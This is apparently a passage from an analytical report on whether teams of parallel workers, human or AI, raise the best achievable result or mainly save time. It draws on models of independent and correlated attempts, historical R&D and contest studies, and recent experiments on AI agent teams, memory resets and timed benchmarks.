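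The value of p also depends on how long each attempt lasts. On another of Wang and colleagues' programming tasks, agents had nothing that worked until several hours in. A thousand one-hour attempts would probably all have failed there, though they would have used far more computing than one 12-hour attempt. When workers make separate attempts, each still has to go through all the serial steps of the job.

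### A hundred workers or a hundred fresh starts

The tables count attempts, and one worker can make more than one, so they don't show that more workers reach a better result. A hundred workers who make one attempt each can expect 75, while a lone worker who makes one attempt can expect 50, but that difference comes from the number of attempts.

Suppose 100 equally able workers each spend a day on a job and someone keeps the best result. Now suppose one such worker does the job 100 times, spending a day on each attempt and starting from nothing each time. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores at most x, the chance that the best of the 100 attempts scores at most x is F(x)^100 in both cases. The expected best result, the chance of an exceptional result and the chance of total failure are therefore the same. The only difference is that the 100 workers finish in one day instead of 100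 days.

If this is right, the whole gain from separate attempts is in speed, even when the score rises a lot. Separate attempts are the best case for the view that parallel workers mainly save time, because no worker learns from another.

The lone worker may need less total work. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a success is easy to recognise. The group uses 100 worker-days whatever happens. The lone worker can stop at the first success, which takes about 20 days on average, and has the same 99.4% chance as the group of succeeding within 100 days.

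The argument depends on what the lone worker does with the extra time. If a lone agent only continues its first attempt, its progress may level off at 50. Comparing it with 100 separate agents, all run until they stop improving, would then make the larger workforce's ceiling look 25 points higher, even though a lone agent that started again would have closed the gap. A fair test of whether parallel workers raise the ceiling has to let the lone agent start again.

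Wang and colleagues' pair of cooperating agents beat a lone agent that had the same 12 agent-hours. The pair averaged 57.4 points, but the better of two separate six-hour attempts averaged 57.6. A lone agent could therefore expect about the same score as the pair if it wiped its memory after six hours, started again, and kept the better result. The comparison covers a single task, and Wang and colleagues took the six-hour scores from 12-hour runs, so agents that knew they had only six hours might have paced themselves differently.

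An AI agent can start afresh because its operator can delete the record of the session. A person can't, so their second attempt is not independent of the first. A chemist who has spent a month on one synthesis begins the next attempt with the old one in mind. This may help, since she knows what failed, and Scherer notes that such learning strengthens the case for working in sequence. It may also keep her close to an idea she should have dropped.

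The lone worker also needs enough time. A hundred one-day attempts take a little over three months, which many projects could wait, but ten thousand take 27 years. Computing power that sits idle while one agent works through its attempts doesn't shorten the wait.

Finally, someone has to recognise the best result. With a verifier this is trivial. Without one, suppose that a judge's errors have a standard deviation of τ and that they are independent of how good the attempts are. The expected quality of the attempt the judge picks is

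μ + σa(N) × σ/√(σ² + τ²).

If the errors vary as much as the attempts do, the last factor is 0.71, and the pick from 100 attempts averages 68 instead of 75. A judge who can't tell good from bad picks at random and averages 50, however many attempts there are. Errors in judging reduce the value of making many attempts, but the loss is the same whether the attempts are made at the same time or one after another. However, if nobody can tell when an attempt has succeeded, the lone worker loses the option of stopping early.

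### When the attempts resemble one another

So far every attempt has been an independent draw. Real attempts often have something in common, such as the same training or the same favourite method. The simplest way to model this is to write the score of attempt i as

Xᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ).

All the Z's are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term Z₀ is common to every attempt and Zᵢ belongs to attempt i alone, so ρ is the correlation between any two scores. Choosing the best attempt can't improve Z₀, because every attempt has the same one. It can only pick out a high Zᵢ. The expected best is therefore

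μ + σ√(1 − ρ) a(N).

With ρ at 0.5, the gain shrinks to 0.71 times its size and the best of 100 attempts reaches 68, about the same as with 16 independent ones. With ρ at 0.9, it reaches 58, about the same as with three. If ρ is 1, every attempt gives the same result, so extra attempts add nothing.

The fresh-start argument fails here for most human work. Suppose that half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from luck on the day. A hundred different people can expect a best score of 75. One person of average ability who makes 100 attempts can expect 68, because only her luck varies between attempts. She would need about 3,000 attempts to match the group. If someone in the group knows a technique she will never discover, she may never match the group's best score. A varied workforce can therefore raise the best result the work will ever reach,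 even if its members never communicate.

A group of identical AI agents lacks this advantage. A hundred copies of one model have the same blind spots as one copy restarted a hundred times, so the correlation lowers both results equally and running in parallel still saves only time. Applying the factor √(1 − ρ) to Wang and colleagues' standard deviation of 11.8 would count the correlation twice. That figure came from copies of one model on one task, so it already excludes whatever those copies have in common, and the formula for independent attempts applies to it directly. The factor is needed when σ comes from a mixed group, such as a range of human experts, and is used to predict the results of many copies of one worker.

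Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how similar AI-generated attempts are by generating 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They gave each agent five related papers and asked for a new idea. They tried five ways of organising the agents, including repeated self-criticism and a tournament between proposals, with five language models. They then used a program to turn each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area.

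The average distance was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers from the same areas, so the AI-generated ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The pattern held in 11 of 12 broad fields, all except mathematics. It also held for all five ways of organising the agents, even though the instructions asked for novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before".

Mixing different workers helped only partly. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, and those from different agent designs were 0.572 apart, so either kind of variety closed at most about 40% of the gap. The ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than were later human papers that cited those starting papers (0.410). Part of this difference may come from how the human papers were selected, because each had to cite only one of the five.

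These distances measure differences in the ideas' topics, not their quality, so they do not give a value for ρ. Nobody carried out the ideas, and a narrower set could still contain the best one. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest set of ideas, which is some evidence that a more capable model does not automatically explore more widely.

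Other work supports this. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) finds that 74% of the AI-written economics papers it examined used the same research design, which compares the change in outcomes for a group affected by a policy with the change for an unaffected group. A system that mostly relies on this design will tend to study only questions that the design can answer. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a study by Moon and colleagues in which each additional AI-written essay contributed fewer new ideas than each additional human essay, and the gap grew as more essays were added. If the same is true of research, comparisons at ten or a hundred attempts will understate the gap at ten thousand.

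Human researchers overlap as well. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin point out that many ways of attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, so people who have never met may choose the same one. Some duplication happens by chance. In Scherer's game of darts, about 36 of 100 random throws at a board with 100 payoffs hit a payoff someone had already claimed. Scherer warns that duplicates will be more common when one organisation runs all the attempts and prefers certain broad approaches.

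### Several prototypes at once

Governments and companies weighed parallel attempts against successive ones long before AI agents existed. The RAND Corporation asked whether the US Air Force, which it advised, should pay for several competing aircraft designs when only one would enter service. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

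Scherer retells a numerical example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. A fighter aircraft prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good, and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The chance of a good design is 40%. Nelson compared building a single prototype with building several at once. Scherer added a strategy in which the developer builds one prototype, drops it if the design is poor, and tries another, up to three in total. The figures for three at once follow from the same assumptions.

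| Strategy | Chance of finding a good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to three in turn | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and quicker than building one, because the second often saves the developer from finishing a poor design. The last two rows match the fresh-start argument exactly. Three attempts have the same 78% chance of producing a good design whether they run together or in turn. Running them together saves about 19 months but costs $10.4 million more, so it is worth doing if a month's delay costs the Air Force more than about $540,000. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, which makes three at once the best of the four options.

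The atomic bomb project had an even more urgent deadline. In 1942 the US authorities backed five ways of producing bomb material, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and continued four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges, one of the favourites in December 1941, had proved unworkable by the end of 1942, although they later became poorer countries' preferred method. Trying the methods one at a time might have cost less but would have been a poor plan during a war.

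Working in sequence can also raise the chance of eventual success if the budget limits the number of attempts. Scherer considered experiments that cost $1,000 each and succeed 1% of the time, with a success worth $25,000 a year. If all the experiments must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If they can run in four yearly rounds that end with the first success, it pays to plan for as many as 264, and the chance rises to 93%. The developer can afford to plan a longer search because the early rounds often make the later ones unnecessary. However, the expected time rises from one year to nearly two.

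### More entrants in a contest

People also differ from identical attempts because their effort can depend on how many others are trying. A contestant with 19 rivals has less chance of winning than one with 14 and may not work as hard. Economists have therefore often advised organisers to limit entry, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two. But more entrants also mean more draws from the distribution, and the organiser cares mainly about the best entry.

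Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve algorithmic problems. For each problem, the site split contestants into rooms, usually of 15 to 20 people who competed directly with one another. Room sizes varied for fairly arbitrary reasons, such as people signing up but not appearing. Using data from 9,661 such contests on 645 problems, the researchers compared rooms of different sizes that had worked on the same problem, adjusting for contestants' skill ratings.

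Each extra entrant lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. The extra attempts seem to have made up for most of the lost effort, but they didn't raise the top score over this range.

The result was different for problems that combined several areas of knowledge. An extra entrant raised the top score on these by about 2.2 points, though the margin of error is large, and lowered it by about 5.5 points on problems from a single area. Many attempts are worth more when nobody knows beforehand which approach will succeed. One single-area problem was to work out how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. This requires knowing a standard mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A mixed problem about basketball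 tactics required geometry, graph theory and probability. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 had one that worked.

TopCoder scores reflect speed as well as the quality of the solution, because points fall from the moment a contestant opens a problem. A higher top score may therefore mean that someone found the same solution sooner. The loss of effort is specific to people who compete for prizes or status, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in AI agents that all receive the same instructions. The contestants' variety of approaches may be harder to reproduce with copies of one model. After one especially hard problem, a contestant wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently".

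## Sharing results while the work goes on

Workers who make separate attempts each have to take every step themselves, even if a colleague took the same step an hour earlier. If they share their results as they go, they can all continue from the furthest point any of them has reached.

Park and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. A job consists of m improvements that have to come in a fixed order, and a verifier confirms each one. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time that worker i needs to find improvement j. If the workers share nothing, the job ends when the fastest of them has found all m improvements, which takes

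T(separate) = minᵢ (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ).

If they share, everyone moves on as soon as anyone finds the next improvement, and the job takes

T(team) = minᵢ Xᵢ₁ + minᵢ Xᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ Xᵢₘ.

The team is never slower than the separate workers in this model, because nobody has to be quick at every stage.

Suppose there are five improvements to find, each takes one worker ten hours on average, and finding them is a matter of luck, so someone who has searched for eight hours is no closer than someone who has just begun. Five workers who share their results find an improvement every two hours on average and have all five in ten hours. If the same workers search separately, the first to find all five takes about 27 hours.

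A lone worker would need 50 hours on average, which equals the team's total worker-hours, while the five separate workers use about 136. So in this model, sharing progress makes a group much better than the same number of separate workers, but no better than one person who has five times as long, since a lone worker can already build on all the progress made.

The comparison changes if some workers could never find certain improvements, because sharing then raises the best result the group can reach. Suppose each worker has an even chance of being able to find any given improvement, and extra time doesn't help those who can't. A lone worker then has about a 3% chance of completing all five improvements. If five workers work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes all five is 15%. If they share, they miss an improvement only when none of them can find it, so they complete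 all five 85% of the time.

Whether a lone worker could match that depends on why workers miss a step. An agent may miss a step because of the idea it happened to try first, in which case it can save its progress and start again. But a chemist who has never heard of a technique may miss the step every time.

### Dead ends and mergers

Sharing results can also keep workers from repeating approaches that others have already found useless. In the teams that Wang and colleagues studied, agents were told to post clear failures as well as clear successes on the shared forum. On one task, finding the source of groundwater contamination from well readings, most teams made a habit of announcing which settings they would try next. This worked only moderately well. In two runs where the researchers could match announcements to what agents then did, about a third of the announcements were for settings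 that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

In some jobs, workers can combine whole solutions. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings with an error at least 10% smaller than its own program's. After a year the leading team, BellKor, had cut the error by 8.43%. It merged with BigChaos and reached 9.44% in 2008. The two then merged with Pragmatic Theory to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which passed 10% in June 2009. That gave the other contestants 30 days to respond, and many of them merged into a team called The Ensemble. The two merged teams tied on the final test at 10.06%, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

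Merging helped because different programs make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. If two programs have errors with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If the errors of two equally good programs have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions is about 2.5% more accurate than using either program alone, while picking one of the two gains nothing. That is a large gain in a contest where the leaders took a year to improve by one percentage point. Averaging only works where the average of two solutions is itself a solution, which isn't true of proofs or aircraft. BellKor could in principle have written its partners' programs itself, and the contest ended before anyone could learn how far it would have got alone.

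### A hundred agents, apart and in teams

The study by Wang and colleagues is the largest comparison in this report of AI agents that share results while they work and agents that don't. It covers 12 tasks, including machine learning, geophysics, structural design and programs for graphics chips. On every task, the researchers ran about 100 separate agents and about ten teams of ten. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on a cybersecurity task. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B.

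Averaged over the tasks, one team of ten agents scored 10% higher than the best of ten separate agents. The best of ten teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents. In each comparison, both sides had the same deadline and agent-hours, but team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task.

The table gives the results for seven of the tasks.

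| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Finding a groundwater contamination | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Fast attention program for a chip | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
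| Choosing which data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Fast text-generation program for a chip | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Much of the average gain from exchange comes from the formal proof task. Without that task, the gain is about 3% with ten agents and 12% with a hundred.

The proof task is also the one where a lone worker with more time might do best. Agents worked on a large mathematical project in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and their score was the share of missing proofs they supplied. An agent that filled a gap could post the proof for its teammates to copy, so the team was partly just dividing the work. But a lone agent's proofs also accumulate in its file, so with 120 hours instead of 12 it might have filled as many gaps as the team of ten. Nobody ran it for that long. When Wang and colleagues repeated the task with a stronger model, DeepSeek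 V4.1 Flash, the separate agents finished about a point ahead of the teams at every budget.

The attention program is better evidence that sharing raises the best result agents can reach. Separate agents had stalled just below 12 on it, so hundreds more fresh starts would probably have added little. Yet eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 separate agents.

At a budget of 100, teams scored lower than separate agents on two tasks, the text-generation program and, by a small margin, the choice of data to label. Almost every attempt at the text-generation program failed, so agents had little to share. Teams led only slightly on the advertising task, because ten separate agents already came within a few percent of the best score anyone reached. Using a single team of ten is also risky, because it gives only one result instead of ten to choose from. A single team scored below the best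 of ten separate agents on four of the 12 tasks.

The stronger model generally gained less from teamwork. On the eight tasks that Wang and colleagues repeated with it, teams beat separate agents at every budget on three and matched them on three. On the cybersecurity task, separate agents led until both reached the maximum score. Sharing results seems to help most when a task is hard for the model but not hopeless, because agents then have partial successes to pass on.

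How results reach other workers also matters. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that handed out work and collected reports. The workers could not see one another's results. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. On three tasks, the managed teams did worse than separate agents at every budget. Workers waited for instructions, and they learned of one another's discoveries only if the manager passed them on.

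*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports a weaker result for teams on simulated chores, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away. A team had the highest average score, but the difference from a single agent was too small to be statistically reliable. The team made 32.2 evaluation calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent.

### Does the lone worker catch up?

On the network task, Wang and colleagues' pair of cooperating agents beat a lone agent that worked twice as long, mostly because the pair effectively made two attempts. A lone agent can catch up with a pair by starting over, but not by continuing the same attempt. The results differ for larger teams. Each row below uses 120 agent-hours on the same task.

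| Use of the 120 agent-hours | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Ten separate agents for 12 hours | 69.1 |
| Twenty separate agents for 6 hours | 71.4 |
| Ten teams of two for 6 hours | 75.5 |
| One team of ten for 12 hours | 79.0 |

A lone agent that wiped its memory every six hours and kept its best result could expect to score 71.4 after 120 hours. The team of ten averaged 79.0 after 12 hours. The lone agent could eventually expect to match that score, but it would need between 50 and 100 separate 12-hour attempts. That is 25 to 50 days of work, at least five times as much as the team did. The 75.5 is less certain because it is the best score from the ten pairs that Wang and colleagues ran. In curves fitted to the scores, the pairs are slightly behind the separate agents.

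So starting again from nothing is a poor substitute for sharing results in a large team, because it discards the progress along with the bad habits. A lone worker who kept the progress would compare better with the team.

### When everyone copies the same idea

Sharing results across a larger team does not always help. Wang and colleagues tested teams of different sizes on four tasks. Scores rose with team size at first, but on all four tasks they fell between 64 and 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 separate agents.

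Part of the reason is that ten teams produce ten results to choose from. On the network task, teams averaged 2.3 standard deviations above lone agents, which more than made up for having ten results to choose from instead of 100. One big team produces only one result, so it would have to be much better on average to make up for the lack of choice, and it wasn't.

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the gap between many small teams and one large one. Wang and colleagues had only two runs each at 64 and 100 agents, and only one at 100 agents for the attention program. The forum index in these teams listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent hadn't read, so agents may have missed some useful findings. Two teams of 50 also reached the maximum score on the network task, which suggests that large teams don't always do badly.

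Wang and colleagues think that large teams settle on one solution too early. Their forum records show that in one team of nine agents on the groundwater task, six agents resubmitted another agent's solution within ten minutes of its posting, and eight of the nine finished with the same score.

When workers copy one another, the group makes fewer independent searches. In Park and colleagues' model, five workers who share their results need ten hours on average. If they copy one another so closely that they make only two independent searches, the average rises to 25 hours, almost as long as the 27 hours that five separate workers would take.

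Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found the same kind of convergence on 11 optimisation tasks with a verifier. Models from different families produced structurally different solutions when they worked apart, but their proposals converged within one round when they read one another's complete solutions. Agents mostly stayed close to the first solution they saw. Ann and colleagues therefore argue that agents should not exchange complete solutions by default, and that what agents share and when matters more than how many agents there are.

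### How closely people should be connected

Researchers who study human organisations raised a similar worry much earlier. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) simulated 100 people looking for the best string of 20 binary digits. Each digit's contribution to a string's score depended on several other digits, so a string could score higher than every string that differed by one digit and still be far from the best. In every round, each person copied a contact who was doing better or, if no contact was, tried changing one digit of their own string.

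When everyone could see everyone else, scores rose fastest, but the whole group soon held the same mediocre string and stopped improving. When people stood in a line and saw only their neighbours, good strings spread slowly, so different strings survived longer. This group's score was higher once both groups had plateaued, but an early deadline would have favoured the fully connected group.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) and got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people drilled for oil on a map of an imaginary desert. Each player could see where three others had drilled and what they had found. Mason and Watts varied who was linked to whom, so that results spread faster in some groups than in others. People who could see others' results did better on average than people who explored alone, and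 groups where results spread quickly did better than groups where they spread slowly.

The results may differ for several reasons. The simulated people always copied a contact who was ahead, whereas real players sometimes kept exploring, and their choices depended on the network around them. The game lasted only 15 rounds, which may have been too few for the drawback of a fast network to appear. Mason and Watts also compared a narrower range of networks. Everyone in their groups had three contacts, while Lazer and Friedman's networks ranged from a line to a group in which everyone saw everyone.

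Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer examined how often groups find the best solution, which neither earlier study settles, in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018). Groups of three people tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some saw their partners' routes all the time, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made groups less likely to find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact had a high average and also found the best route about as often as people who worked apart.

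The result fits with the success of many small teams of agents, although three people solving a route puzzle are very different from a laboratory. In both cases, members benefit from one another's discoveries without all following the same one. The result also suggests that a group that has converged could recover if its members stopped looking at what everyone had done before.

### Restarting with a cleared memory

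*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* tests a drastic version of this on AI agents. At intervals, the researchers deleted every agent's session and all the candidate solutions except the best one so far. The agents then started again from that solution, with no record of how they had reached it.

They compared a single agent, four separate agents, and a team of four agents that could read one another's candidates, each with the same total budget of $20 or $40 per run. Only the team had its memory cleared, three times per run. The team had the best average result on all four tasks, 10% above the separate agents and 22% above the single agent. On one task, a contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, the separate agents improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. The team was slightly behind them on this problem before its memory was first cleared.

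Judging from the logs, agents seem to stop improving because they make smaller changes and give up too early. On the rectangle problem, a typical early proposal changed around 100 lines of code, but the single agent was soon changing only a few. On another task, writing a fast program for a simulated processor, the single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, nearly always after declaring that they could get no further. One wrote "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration" when its program took 1,710 cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and the team with restarts reached 1,077.

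After a restart, agents made large changes again. In one team, a fresh agent tried a new way of reading values from memory. Its first version was slower than the existing program, and its second only matched it. Combining this method with a small trick from a teammate's code then cut the program's running time from 1,201 cycles to 1,136. The restart seems to have made the agent willing to try such a large change.

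Restarts have diminishing returns too. The first raised the team's average score on the rectangle problem by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%, so there seems to be a limit to how far restarting can raise the score.

The main comparison can't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of working as a team, because the single agent and the separate agents never restarted. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment on the rectangle problem. They took each setup at a point where its results had levelled off and gave every agent 30 more proposals, with its memory either kept or cleared.

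| Setup | Score at the start | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting | Score after restarting | Cost of the restarted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 880,753 | 1.6% | 4.5% | about 920,000 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 984,380 | 1.9% | 7.0% | about 1,053,000 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 951,931 | 1.4% | 9.2% | about 1,040,000 | $15.32 |

Restarting helped all three. The team gained most, but it started lower and finished slightly below the separate agents. There were only three runs of each kind, and the team's gain of 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The experiment is good evidence that clearing the memory helps, but there is very little evidence that communication adds to the benefit.

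### One agent with restarts and good notes

The lone agent in that experiment received less than a quarter of the team's money because it made 30 proposals, while the team made 120. It could have restarted four times with the same budget, and it is still unclear whether it would then have caught up.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It first examines how lone agents get stuck. Eight runs of the same agent on one programming task levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100, and a map of the programs by similarity showed that most runs stayed near their early ideas. The agents' software regularly replaced their chat history with a summary, but this was not enough to get them unstuck.

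The remedy is to clear the agent's chat history at set points, which Cai and colleagues call flushing, and start four copies from the same files. Each copy works for a while, and then only the one with the best score continues. The copies never communicate. Unlike the agents in the forgetting study, they keep all the files the earlier agent produced, including any notes.

Given equal spending, this method averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst score any run achieved on a task and 1 is the best. The best of four separate agents averaged 0.54, and a single uninterrupted agent averaged 0.47. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 of the tasks.

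| Method | Average on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|
| One agent, uninterrupted | 0.45 |
| One agent that restarts with its files | 0.55 |
| Four copies that keep the chat history, best one continues | 0.57 |
| Four copies with an empty chat history, best one continues | 0.71 |

The second row shows a lone worker with restarts and good notes. It beats the agent that carries on without restarting, but not on every task. On polyomino packing, restarting lowered the average from 88.6 to 85.9, and on a code-breaking task the uninterrupted agent did better than all the alternatives. The benefit of a fresh start also depends partly on chance. In one packing run, three of the four fresh copies stayed close to the existing program, while the fourth switched to a different approach and raised the score to 93.9. Half of the copies were told to try something different, but they were no more likely than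 the rest to produce the best result.

The four copies in the last row don't communicate, so a single agent could do their work in turn from the saved files. Running them at once only saves time. On Cai and colleagues' usual schedule, this would cut the elapsed time by a little more than half if time were proportional to spending.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from a system that does not rely on one long session. An adviser with no session history hands each experiment to a separate worker, and the adviser and workers coordinate through a shared record. On four software tasks, the system was behind the best alternative after a quarter of the budget but ahead of it at the end, so a short trial would have led to the wrong choice of design.

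None of these studies compares a communicating team with a lone agent that restarts, keeps notes and has the same total budget, and none runs both until they stop improving. Cai and colleagues did not test a communicating team, and Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that restarted from its own best work.

A laboratory that wants ten independent views of a problem generally has to hire ten people, but an operator could run a team of ten AI agents one at a time, saving one agent's session, loading another, and returning to the first later. The agents would read and write the same forum posts in turn. Apart from any effects of the clock, their results would be as good as if they had run together, but would take ten times as long. So if ten agents with a forum get further than one agent with a single long memory, the cause must be the ten separate memories and what passes between them,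 because running the agents at the same time only adds speed.

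## Timed tests of AI agent teams

A test can distinguish a gain in speed from a gain in the best achievable result by recording the scores of a team and a lone agent as both work on the same task, and checking whether the lone agent's score eventually catches up with the team's. This is quicker than running the team's members one at a time.

### Three agents rebuilding a program

Anthropic published curves of this kind in May 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The task came from ProgramBench, a collection of 200 open-source programs. An agent gets a compiled program it can run, along with the program's documentation, and has to write a working copy from scratch in any programming language. Hidden tests check how closely the copy behaves like the original. Anthropic left out 34 programs because the originals themselves scored below 0.9, and used the other 166.

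Anthropic compared a lone agent with a team of three agents working at the same time. All three had the same tools and saw the full task description, and one also coordinated the work and submitted the final program. They could message one another and use Git, which tracks changes to shared files, to merge their code. Each team member could use up to a million tokens. Anthropic scored the unfinished programs after every 100,000 tokens to track progress throughout the run.

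The team was ahead for most of the run and reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as the lone agent. Towards the end, the scores levelled off and converged. A third setup, in which a lead agent could start up to four helpers at once, was faster than the lone agent but slower than the team of three, and finished at about the same level. These results match what we would expect from the argument for speed.

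The team used more tokens to reach that result. Under Amdahl's law, if a third of the job is serial, three workers are 1.8 times as fast as one, and no team of any size could be more than three times as fast. The true serial share may be smaller than a third, since duplicated work and merge conflicts also slow a team down.

Anthropic derived these times by dividing the number of tokens each agent read and wrote by fixed speeds, then adding the actual time the agent's tools took. They leave out delays from busy servers, so they are a fair basis for comparing ways of organising the work. But a real team may gain less if its members have to compete for the same hardware.

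The flat part of the curves is also hard to interpret. An agent that has submitted its program or run out of tokens cannot improve its score, so its curve goes flat whether or not more work would have helped. The test is close to a run-to-plateau comparison, but the agents' final scores might have differed more with larger budgets.

Anthropic also tried teams on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. A team of five, with a combined limit of 5 million tokens, answered 85.4% of them correctly. A lone agent with a limit of 10 million answered 84.3%. The difference is about 14 questions, so the two scored about the same, but the team took a fifth of the time on average.

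A fivefold speed-up from five workers would mean that they lost no time to serial steps or coordination, which is hard to believe. The token limits probably explain part of the speed-up, because the lone agent could keep searching on a hard question for 10 million tokens, while each team member had to stop after one million. On questions that earlier Claude models usually got wrong, the team was typically about three times as fast, and on the easiest questions it was no faster.

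The highest score, 88.5%, came from a different setup, in which a coordinator with no search tools assigned searches to helpers and waited for all of them to report back. This setup gave about 53 more correct answers than the lone agent, too large a difference to attribute to chance. However, the coordinator had no token limit, so the comparison did not hold the amount of work equal. Each helper also had the benefit of starting with an empty memory, which a lone agent could get by starting again.

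### Ten agents catching up with a hundred

In Anthropic's later test of Claude Opus 5.5, groups of 10 and 30 agents trailed a group of 100 at two hours but later caught up. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and adding more agents helped much less.

A hundred agents do 200 agent-hours of work in two hours. Thirty agents need six hours and 40 minutes to do as much, and ten need 20 hours. If the smaller groups caught up sooner than that, they matched the large group with less total work. The comparison at two hours gives every group an equal deadline, and the later ones come closer to running each group to its plateau. Together they are good evidence that the extra 70 or 90 agents mostly saved time.

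Comparisons between teams of ten and 100 agents are not evidence that the first ten agents only sped up the work. A team of ten already has ten separate memories and can try several approaches, so it may be able to catch up with 100 agents even if a lone agent never could. One would also expect diminishing returns if extra agents simply gave the group more attempts.

### The same tokens for one agent and for nine

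In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compared a lone agent with a team more directly. They trained a language model to work in organisations. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others, and all of them shared files and a message board. During training, every agent in an organisation received the same reward, based on the organisation's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel.

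One of their tests followed the design of a timed experiment in the Opus 5.5 system card. A lone agent and a team of up to nine agents had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research each of 100 questions from DRACO, a set of complex requests with marking schemes written by experts. When the time was up, the team's chief executive agent dismissed the others and wrote the final report with no time limit. The team scored lower than the lone agent at three minutes, because it spent much of that time planning and hiring, but scored higher at the longer limits.

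These comparisons gave the team and the lone agent the same deadline, so the team did more work. Zarov and colleagues therefore ran separate equal-work comparisons, in which the lone agent could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the full team. They also ran eight agents that shared nothing and had another copy of the model choose among their answers. The table gives percentage scores on five of the benchmarks.

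| Task | Lone agent | Lone agent with the team's tokens | Best of eight separate agents, as chosen by the model | Team of up to nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions (DRACO) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

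On the research questions, the team scored about seven points higher than an ordinary lone agent, but only 1.4 points higher than a lone agent that wrote as many tokens as the team. On the proofs, matching the number of tokens almost eliminated the team's lead. Across the 11 benchmarks where the team beat an ordinary lone agent, the extra tokens closed about four-fifths of the gap. Most of the team's advantage in score therefore came from doing more work, which one agent could also do.

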